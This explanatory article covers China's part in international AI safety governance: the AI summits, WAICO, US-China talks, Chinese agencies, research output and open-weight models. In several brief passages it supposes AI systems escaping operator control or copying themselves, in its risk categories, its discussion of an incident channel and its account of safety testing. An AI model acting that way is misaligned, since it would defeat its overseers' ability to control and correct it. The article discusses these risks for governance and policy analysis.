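# China's participation in international AI safety governance

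## Which forums deal with AI safety, and who speaks for China in them?

International AI safety governance consists of the meetings, expert bodies and agreements through which governments try to limit the dangers of advanced AI. Britain held the first government summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China attended. Since then, China has joined most of the forums open to it, founded its own in Shanghai and opened talks with the United States. The main gap in its participation is the network of state testing institutes, which the US and its partners formed without China.

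Most of these discussions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, so nobody can list its dangerous uses in advance as a regulator might for a pesticide. Delegates usually sort the dangers by cause into misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. An accident is unintended harm, as when a model gives a hospital bad advice or fails in a way its makers did not foresee. Loss of control, the most disputed category, is when an AI system follows a course its operators did not choose and can no longer stop.

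The cause matters to diplomats because rivals can more easily discuss loss of control, which has no obvious culprit, than misuse, which usually has a suspect, often the other side. For example, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

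### The forums and what they can bind

| Forum | Who belongs | Is China in? | Is anything binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments invited by the host, with companies and researchers | Yes | No: declarations and voluntary pledges |
| Network of AI safety institutes | State testing bodies or offices from Britain, the US, Japan, France, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, among others | No | No: joint tests and technical papers |
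| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Not as a state | No: scientific reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Yes | No: discussion |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding states by November 2026; open to any state | Yes, as founder and host | The founding agreement binds states that ratify it; no rules on AI models yet |
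| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | Yes | No published treaty |

Little in the right-hand column is legally binding. Governments at a summit sign a political declaration, which needs no ratification and carries no penalty. Sixteen developers of frontier models promised in Seoul to test their systems for severe risks and to publish their plans for handling them before the Paris summit, but no one had the power to enforce that promise either. Six fully kept it, four partly kept it and six fell short, according to a civil-society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

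The UN forums have the widest membership but no more legal force than the others. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that they cannot lead to binding regulation of AI and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. He thinks WAICO might fill this gap by adopting binding principles of its own, though that is speculation so far. He lists its functions under the founding agreement as matching supply with demand, building capacity, aligning national rules and standards, and cooperating on research, all for civilian AI. WAICO could do all of this without giving orders to its members. The duties that clearly bind members are the ordinary ones of membership, such as paying contributions and giving a year's notice before leaving.

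Even those duties apply only once the agreement is in force, which requires three ratifications. China ratified on 6 November 2026, and Vesti.ru, in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported Russia's acceptance on 18 November. Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), said the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

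Membership follows political lines more than technical ones. The Business Times, in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, noted that no G7 or EU country had joined WAICO. SESEC, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, counted 37 members after the summer's accessions: 16 from Asia (including Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network, which few other governments have sought to do. For most states, the choice is between the network, which has many of the laboratories and testers, and WAICO, which promises help to countries with little AI of their own. Members of both groups meet at the UN and the summits.

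Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. In Track 2, academics, retired officials and other private experts meet without authority to commit anyone. Track 1.5 mixes the two, with officials typically attending in a personal capacity. ITU describes recurring Track 2 dialogues between Chinese and American experts, including meetings in Thailand in 2024 and a series involving Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Participants worked through simulated crises, which let them test scenarios that their governments would not discuss in public. Many of the Chinese experts work at state universities or at institutes under a ministry, so the distinction between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is less clear on the Chinese side. A good Track 2 paper may show which ideas Beijing is willing to hear, but it does not show that Beijing has accepted them.

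### One Chinese word for safety and security

Bessent has said that the US–China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One source of misunderstanding is the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to choose between them. English-speaking AI specialists use "safety" for preventing accidents and loss of control, and "security" for protection from enemies, crime and political threats.

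Translators do not always agree on whether to write "safety" or "security". When President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he asked for closer coordination against the "safety risks" of AI, according to Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) summarised the request as one about "AI security risks", despite using "safety" in its headline. Both phrases presumably translate *anquan*, which can mean either. Xi also asked that AI remain under human control, which favours "safety", but a reader who saw only "AI security risks" could fairly think of hackers or chip sanctions.

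The same ambiguity between safety and security occurs within single sentences of longer texts. China (2025) submitted the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's 2023 statement of principles, in Chinese to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. One sentence in it asks countries to hold a common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable view of *anquan*, and to give equal weight to development and *anquan*. The first use must mean security, since Chinese diplomats have long used those four adjectives about relations between states. The second echoes the Communist Party's domestic formula about balancing growth with security, but a foreign reader who sees "development and safety" in a document about AI could easily take it as a call for careful engineering.

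Translation from English into Chinese can also cause confusion. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which observers in London read as a turn towards crime and national security. The standard Chinese rendering of the two names can be identical, so a reader in Beijing may miss the change.

The larger danger is that two delegations can approve a sentence about *anquan* but understand it to impose different duties, one expecting data on how models behave in tests and the other expecting help against hostile content. Chinese regulators use the word broadly. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, covers model defects, data leaks and the use of AI to sway public opinion. Delegates can avoid most of this confusion by naming the harm they mean, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. It also helps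 to know which Chinese agency is speaking, because the agencies deal with different kinds of *anquan*.

### Who does what in Beijing

China's AI policy comes from the Communist Party's leadership, above all Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee. It passes through Party commissions that coordinate the ministries, none of which has sole charge of AI. The commissions for cyberspace, science and technology, foreign affairs and national security can all claim authority over AI. They meet in private and publish little, so outsiders mostly see the ministries that carry out their decisions.

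The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most direct control over AI models. The same staff also serve as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which gives the agency more weight than an ordinary regulator. It led work on the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require any company offering the Chinese public a chatbot able to shape opinion to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Much of its experience is in controlling online content. Its best-known international venue is the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, and it has not publicly led for China in any of the forums in the table.

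The Ministry of Science and Technology is more directly involved in research. It runs national research programmes and led the drafting of rules for ethical review of scientific work, including some AI research. A 2023 reorganisation moved several of its functions elsewhere but gave it the daily work of the Party's new science and technology commission. Its research role made it the natural ministry to send to a summit on the risks of frontier models.

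Two other agencies have a low profile abroad but matter more at home. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms and electronics manufacturing and plays a large part in writing industrial standards for AI. It also represents China in the ITU, where engineers and officials negotiate technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, steers large investments and coordinates the "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy. If China promised to limit or monitor large computing centres, these agencies would probably have to carry out the promise, even if neither had negotiated it.

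The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology, including rare earths, and handles trade disputes. It has little say over how Chinese companies test their AI models. It became involved in AI diplomacy because Washington and Beijing added AI to the agenda of talks the ministry was already holding.

The foreign ministry, by contrast, has very little control over AI companies but the broadest role abroad. It speaks at the UN, manages WAICO's accessions and handles arms control, including military AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for limits on AI and close cooperation, while the American representative rejected global governance of AI (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). A month later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promoted China's work on capacity-building, which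 means help with training, computing and know-how for countries that have little AI. He said that every country should be able to develop AI in its own way (Zaobao, *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径*, 2026). The ministry can work on both subjects without directing Chinese laboratories.

### How the lead changes

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley Park. More senior officials from other parts of the state handled WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in 2025, according to SESEC, and Xi announced its launch at Shanghai's AI conference the following July. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the event, lists Wang's seat on the Party's Political Bureau before his government post.

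The work then passed down to Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, who watched representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign the agreement on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The standing committee of China's legislature then approved it (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later the foreign ministry invited more countries to join and promised to get the organisation running (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Beijing treated the founding of WAICO as diplomacy, and the science ministry had no visible part in these steps.

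The leadership of China's delegation in AI talks with the United States has passed from the foreign ministry to Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official for trade with the US. Officials from the two governments held a single round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. A foreign ministry department head led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. The governments discussed AI again in September 2026 as part of their economic and trade consultations. He Lifeng headed the Chinese delegation, and a commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, briefed the press.

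*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported the exchange on 21 September. Three days later, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) carried the spokesman's fuller account. He called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, which does not rule out the Geneva round as an earlier AI dialogue. He mentioned tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council in the passage that ended with "multiple points of consensus", but discussed AI in a separate sentence that gave no result.

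Beijing's choice of ministry shows how it classifies a subject and who will probably handle the follow-up. At Bletchley, China treated frontier risk as a matter for scientists. In talks with Washington, AI is now scheduled alongside tariffs, and the commerce ministry has said that follow-up to the consultations will run through the same mechanism. The participants in that channel already know each other, since the September meeting was its eighth round. But using it also means that AI risk is discussed amid a dispute over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Xi and Trump still discussed AI three days later.

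The host or counterpart often determines whom China sends, so the choice is limited evidence of Chinese intentions. Britain's technology department organised the Bletchley summit, and China sent a science vice-minister, a reasonable match. In 2024 Washington sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led for the Chinese side. In 2026 the American lead was Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose usual counterpart is He Lifeng. The shift may owe as much to how Washington divides its work as to a Chinese decision to treat AI as a bargaining chip.

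An official's rank is also a poor measure of a country's sincerity. A country hosting a new organisation would be expected to send a senior figure to sign its founding agreement, however little it cared about loss of control. The lead official's portfolio does not determine what is discussed, either. Bessent's channel with China is for trade, but he told an American broadcaster that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported.

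The choice of negotiator also leaves open who would act in an emergency. In September the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In mid-November, EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff it (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Staffing matters a good deal on the Chinese side because a warning might have to pass through three groups before it was sent. The Cyberspace Administration already receives reports of serious network incidents from companies, so it would probably be among the first to hear that a model had escaped its operators' control. The officials who know the Americans are in the trade delegation, and the Party leadership would almost certainly decide whether to admit the incident to Washington.

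## What do China's research, patents and national projects add to its role?

China publishes more AI papers than any other country and receives about three-quarters of the world's AI patents. This output adds less to its role in AI safety governance than might be expected, because representation at the UN doesn't depend on research, and a country with hardly any AI research has the same vote there as China.

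China's research and industry add to its role less directly. They give Beijing experts to send, technical proposals to make and models that people abroad use. An agreement on frontier AI without China would also leave out one of the two main producers. China's position as a producer probably matters most, although this claim is based more on reasoning than on documented examples.

### How China's rank changes with the measure

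The figures below come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, which is a widely used annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

| Measure | China | United States | Leader of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% of world total | 7.3% | China |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | China |
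| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 | US |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | China |
| Citations of AI patents in later patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | US |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | US |

China publishes about 2.4 times as many papers as the United States. Its lead in citations, a rough indication of whether the work is used, is smaller, at about 1.6 to 1. The US still has more of the 100 most-cited papers, but its lead narrowed quickly, from 64 to 33 in 2021 to 46 to 41 in 2024.

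Even the 46 to 41 result could change if Hong Kong were counted with mainland China. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers, and credits a paper to every place where one of its authors works. If at least six of those 15 papers had no mainland author, China and Hong Kong together would come first.

The publication share is also less precise than it looks. Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3% of the 2024 papers to any country, a jump it attributes to changes in the underlying records. Among papers with a known country, China's share would be about 29%. The count covers only papers in English, so it leaves out research published in Chinese.

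China's lead in patents is far larger, but it is weaker evidence of technical strength. Of the roughly 131,000 AI patents granted in 2024, about 98,000 went to China and 16,000 to the US. Patent laws differ between countries, so a Chinese patent and an American one may not represent the same achievement. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones.

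However, citation counts favor older patents, which have had longer to collect citations, and the patent citation figures go back to 2010, when China received far fewer patents. American filings also cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones, so at least some of China's patents are read abroad.

Of these measures, the count of notable models relates most closely to the subject of the safety talks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, picks by hand models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models instead of 50 and 30, which is nearly the same ratio. The counts may differ because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database.

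### How much of the research concerns safety

Only a small part of Chinese AI research deals with the dangers that delegates discuss. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months, a rate of about 180 a year. Based on Stanford HAI's figures, China produced around 46,000 AI publications in 2024, so the safety papers would make up about 0.4% of the total.

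This comparison shows only rough scale, because Concordia AI looked for technical work on frontier risks, whereas Stanford HAI used software to sort computer science papers by topic. The 2024 rate is also old. Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026 (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026, *AI Safety in China*).

The 2024 edition identifies eleven research groups that wrote a substantial portion of the papers. Their subjects included making language models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking behaviour. These are subjects that a British or American testing institute would study.

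China leads the United States in a broader count. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports AI Index figures for "responsible AI" papers at selected conferences. China had 812 in 2025 and the US had 394, whereas a year earlier the US had led by 788 to 322. Responsible AI includes alignment, which means getting a system to do what its makers intend, but it also includes bias, interpretability and governance, so a paper on unfair loan decisions could count even if it had no bearing on loss of control.

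CIW interprets the jump as a structural shift in Chinese research. The AI Index says only that it is consistent with China's lead in AI papers generally. Neither explanation accounts for the American total, which fell by exactly half in one year. A change in the sample of conferences or in how the Index assigned papers to countries could produce such a swing. The reversal is weak evidence without another year of data. The US still has more papers over 2019–2025 as a whole.

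The volume of research may be the wrong measure, because one reliable test of whether a model can copy itself is more useful to a negotiator than a hundred papers on related subjects. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform independently evaluates the safety of models. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An August update reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

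These results give Chinese and foreign experts specific findings to debate, but they do not show that the companies share the researchers' priorities. Observers in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) said that Chinese laboratories treat safety more as compliance than as a research priority.

### What the national plans say about international rules

Beijing's national AI plans are mainly about industry. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for an active part in global AI governance and for research on shared problems such as the safety supervision of robots. It also encouraged Chinese companies to join or lead work on international standards, partly to help them sell AI products and services abroad.

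The State Council's "AI Plus" document of August 2025 is mostly about getting people to use AI. It set a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Under global cooperation, one of the document's six areas of action, the State Council described AI as an international public good, promised help to developing countries and supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance, but set no numerical targets.

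In October 2025, the Communist Party published its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They call for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines on AI, all of which China could adopt alone. They say less about international work, naming AI as a new area of cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment and infrastructure. The proposals also list AI among the fields where China should strengthen its national security, and there *anquan* plainly means "security" rather than "safety".

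China's 2017 plan aimed to get Chinese companies into existing standards bodies, while AI Plus has China offering help and promoting a governance system under the UN. This shift helps explain why Beijing would found WAICO. It reveals little about what limits Beijing would accept on its own developers, because none of these documents commits them to foreign inspection or to stopping at a given level of capability.

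### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the capability gap between American and Chinese models depend on how it is measured. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the leading American model in February 2025.

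The American lead of 2.7% is a difference in scores, so negotiators cannot use it to judge how long Chinese developers would need to catch up. In January 2026, Epoch AI measured that delay by combining many benchmarks into one index of general capability and tracking how long Chinese models took to reach each American level. The lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

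The two estimates can both be right. When models improve quickly, several months of delay may correspond to a small difference in score at any one moment. Both figures also describe a single point in time, and developers in the two countries have since released stronger models.

Neither figure measures danger. A model that is seven months behind overall could be more or less than seven months behind at finding software flaws, so cyber skills need a separate estimate, which should not stand in for the overall gap. Public comparisons also omit systems that companies use only internally. If American laboratories hold back their strongest systems for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the real gap is larger than the published one.

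Hardware could widen the gap. According to Asia Society, Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on recent Blackwell-class chips from the American company Nvidia, which they access through partners outside China. Huawei's alternative is to connect many weaker chips, and it showed a system of 8,192 at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026. Asia Society considers this approach expensive but workable for training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of running trained models. American export controls therefore affect how long China's present position will last.

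### Where output could become influence

#### Experts

Chinese experts sit on international AI panels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Kenya also nominated a member, which suggests that a seat on this panel has little to do with how much research a country produces. Two Chinese experts belong to the UN's scientific panel, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

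A large research community gives Beijing a wider choice of representatives. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The association gives a platform to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and to the scholars Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Foreign specialists knew all three long before the association existed. Xue also spoke at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026, alongside Bengio and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

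It is much harder to tell what these experts have changed. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* gives technical feedback and does not endorse policies. Its membership list shows that Chinese experts had access, but proving their influence would require tracing a passage in the report, or a later government decision, back to a Chinese comment.

#### Standards bodies

China can turn engineering work into rules more directly through technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Each participating country has one vote, but China's size helps it before a ballot, when members need engineers to write proposals, attend meetings and answer objections. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), companies as well as governments can submit proposals,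 which favours a country with large telecoms manufacturers.

A safety group within China's standards system wants countries to recognise each other's model evaluations, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. A developer could then test a model once and have the result accepted elsewhere. Chinese testers would also gain a role abroad without being admitted to the institutes' network. But an American regulator would first have to trust a Chinese laboratory's result, and a common procedure alone does not create that trust.

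The number of Chinese standards proposals doesn't show how much influence they have, because many drafts fail or change beyond recognition, and companies can ignore a published standard unless a regulator or a large customer requires it. Better evidence would be a Chinese proposal on testing frontier models that passed a ballot and then appeared in another country's rules. China clearly has the engineers and the membership in standards bodies to attempt this, but its influence over frontier safety standards is still mostly expected rather than demonstrated.

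#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model starts with the Chinese developer's choices about training data, refusals and safety testing, though it can alter some of them. These choices can therefore spread abroad without diplomatic negotiation.

Download records provide incomplete evidence that Chinese models are being used. Stanford HAI examined downloads up to August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. DeepSeek was popular enough to appear separately among the leading developers. American models had lost share, but mostly to users with no stated affiliation. Some of those users may have been sharing modified Chinese models, which national totals would not show. The records cover only the 200 most popular models each week, or about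 half of all downloads.

China is less prominent in the software around the models. It accounts for 11% of AI projects with at least ten endorsements on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, while the US accounts for 31.7%. Stanford HAI thinks the Chinese figure is probably an underestimate, because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites instead.

Foreign use of Chinese open models could give Beijing leverage if it could withdraw access. It cannot do this for models already published, since downloaded copies keep working. Restricting future models is more plausible. After the Shanghai conference, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* noted media reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open models, but was unsure whether the motive was concern about alignment or fear of losing know-how. Wagner and Lindblad wrote in October that China's new AI export controls did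 not mean the end of open weights.

Open weights also give other governments a reason to want China's cooperation before a model is released. Once dangerous weights are public, no regulator can recall them, so testing a model in Hangzhou before release may protect people in Nairobi or London. This gives China a good argument for being included in testing, but it also gives other governments a reason to complain about how Chinese companies release their models. It is not known whether the popularity of Chinese models abroad has helped Beijing win any concessions in negotiations.

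#### Capability

China had a part in 30 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, so an agreement without China would have left out almost a third of them. If the United States and its allies agreed not to build systems above some level of capability, Chinese developers with a lag of around seven months could reach that level within a year, and Western companies would know this when deciding whether to comply. China's absence would matter much less if the lag were five years.

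This argument is the strongest of the four because it does not depend on Chinese diplomats being persuasive. But while being needed for an agreement lets China block or weaken one, writing the terms takes a different skill. Being needed may not even lead to talks, because a government that shares Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence may prefer tighter chip controls to a shared limit.

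The US–China AI dialogue is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. The United States had obvious reasons to talk to the other main producer of advanced models, but AI was one item in trade talks already under way. An American offer that changed because Chinese models had improved would be clearer evidence, but there is none in the public record.

### What the November 2026 index counts as participation

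The World Internet Conference, the Cyberspace Administration's forum in Wuzhen, has tried to measure how ready countries are to govern frontier AI. Its AI committee assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. All members of the writing group came from Chinese universities and institutes or from the conference itself. Other contributors included staff from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, along with several European experts. The writers present the findings as their own, not as any country's position.

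They graded each country from S, the highest tier, down to D on 22 indicators. One indicator covers participation in international governance and asks whether a country:

- belongs to a specialist international body on AI safety or governance;
- has taken part in AI governance through bodies such as the UN, OECD or UNESCO since 2024;
- is a participating member of SC 42;
- has signed an international statement, common method or consensus document on AI;
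- takes part in joint evaluations or shares evaluation methods;
- has hosted an international AI governance conference since 2024.

A country must meet all six criteria to get an S grade. To get an A, it needs multilateral participation, SC 42 membership, and at least one of specialist membership, joint evaluations or a conference. Fourteen of the 24 countries got an S or an A.

The committee gives no overall scores and warns readers not to treat the exercise as a ranking. Under its published rules, China would get an A or above for participation, since it takes part at the UN, belongs to SC 42 and hosts the Shanghai conference. An S looks doubtful because the committee identifies joint evaluations from the announcements of the AI safety institutes' network, which China has not joined.

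The committee also places China among eight upper-middle-income countries. As a group, these countries need to coordinate better with others, but this may not be true of China individually. The cut-off date of 31 August 2026 is after WAICO's agreement was signed but before the September talks with Washington.

A high tier for participation is weak evidence of influence. A government can host a conference, sign a statement and vote in SC 42 without changing anyone's rules. The committee comes closer to measuring influence when it asks whether foreign institutions have used a country's safety benchmarks or datasets to evaluate models. It is stricter about research output than the headline statistics on papers might suggest. Under the indicator for safety research, a country whose institutions have published papers gets a C if it has no national research programme, risk framework or official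 report.

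## What have Chinese officials done at the AI summits?

China has sent a delegation to every AI summit and endorsed the main declaration at three of the four: Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. It took part in the Seoul summit but joined none of the three texts that governments agreed there. It has also stayed outside the smaller agreements on testing AI models, which began at Bletchley and led to the network of AI safety institutes. Military AI is handled at separate summits, which have their own documents.

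Summit documents list the countries that signed but rarely explain why others did not. The host chooses the guests and may limit some sessions to a few of them. If China is missing from a document, it may have refused to sign, which would suggest that Beijing avoids outside scrutiny, or it may never have had the chance, which would suggest that Western governments shut it out.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

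Britain's invitation to China became public in September 2023, while the British government was accusing Beijing of running a spy in Parliament. *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (Heren, 2023) reported that ministers still intended to engage with China. A week before the summit, former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to withdraw it, according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that the government's stance was also compared to appeasement.

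In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak defended the invitation, arguing that no AI strategy could be serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. Truss doubted that China would keep to any rules, whereas Sunak thought rules were of little use if they left out a leading AI producer. Both could be right, and the Bletchley summit tested neither claim because the governments there did not agree on any rule that a country could break.

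The organisers partly accommodated the critics by reserving some sessions for allies. On the opening day, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told Bloomberg that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions for like-minded countries, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who led the delegation, spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November. According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, an article by the state news agency Xinhua, the delegates promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched two weeks earlier. They asked for more representation of developing countries and offered to help form an international mechanism open to everyone. They also repeated the initiative's language about giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. The article does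 not mention the delegation raising any particular danger, such as loss of control.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, China joined 27 other countries and the EU in warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and described loss of control as a failure to keep a system in line with human intent. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to test them. China has not joined any statement as explicit about frontier risk at the later summits.

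Joining the declaration required few concessions from Beijing. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". China could therefore point to its existing rules on chatbots as its contribution. The declaration also has a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which was already a Chinese priority.

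#### The testing statement on the second day

The next day a smaller group agreed on more practical steps for testing frontier models. *Safety Testing* (2023), Britain's statement as chair, lists ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models built in their territory, before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where companies would offer the models.

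Wu's ministry told Reuters that he had attended the second day's ministerial meeting, although Britain had left him off its list of participants and out of the group photograph. The ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and referred questions about the arrangements to the British. Reuters gave several possible explanations for his omission, including Britain's wish to present a united front and Wu's junior rank compared with leaders such as the US vice president.

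The wording suggests that the drafters didn't have China in mind. Governments were to work with others that had "aligned interests", which is a poor description of Britain and China in 2023. But China also had its own reasons to stay out. The leading American companies did not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a promise to share results with countries where a model was in use would have given China little information. The same promise would have applied to Chinese models with users abroad. This evidence does not show whether Britain asked Wu to join.

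Sunak told reporters that some people had said he shouldn't invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". China did agree to the declaration, but it was not part of the agreement on testing, for which governments would soon set up institutions.

### Seoul, May 2024: four documents

Whether China signed at the Seoul summit depends on the document. People often treat the summit's documents as one, so some report that China signed and others that it refused.

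| Document | Who agreed to it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (21 May) | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Not among them |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science (21 May), an annex to the declaration | The same ten countries and the EU | Not among them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May) | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | Not among them |
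| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first | Zhipu AI signed; the Chinese government was not a party |

The signatory counts for the declaration and the ministerial statement come from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration, as published by the UK government, refers to protecting "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". Beijing would probably have objected to that language, but it may never have had to, because the signatories were the same group of governments that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley.

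The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued at the AI Seoul Summit, is the better test of what China was willing to join because many more governments signed it. Brazil, China and Ireland are the only countries from the Bletchley Declaration that did not join it. Of these three, only China is on the UK government's list of summit participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the other 19 governments on that list all joined the statement.

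The list leaves out eight countries that signed, including Kenya and Mexico. It also names governments but not their delegates, so it does not show who led for China. Still, China was at the summit, and most of the other governments there signed. The signatories included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, so the text can't have been acceptable only to Western democracies.

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to write safety frameworks with risk thresholds and to act to reduce the danger if a model crossed one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

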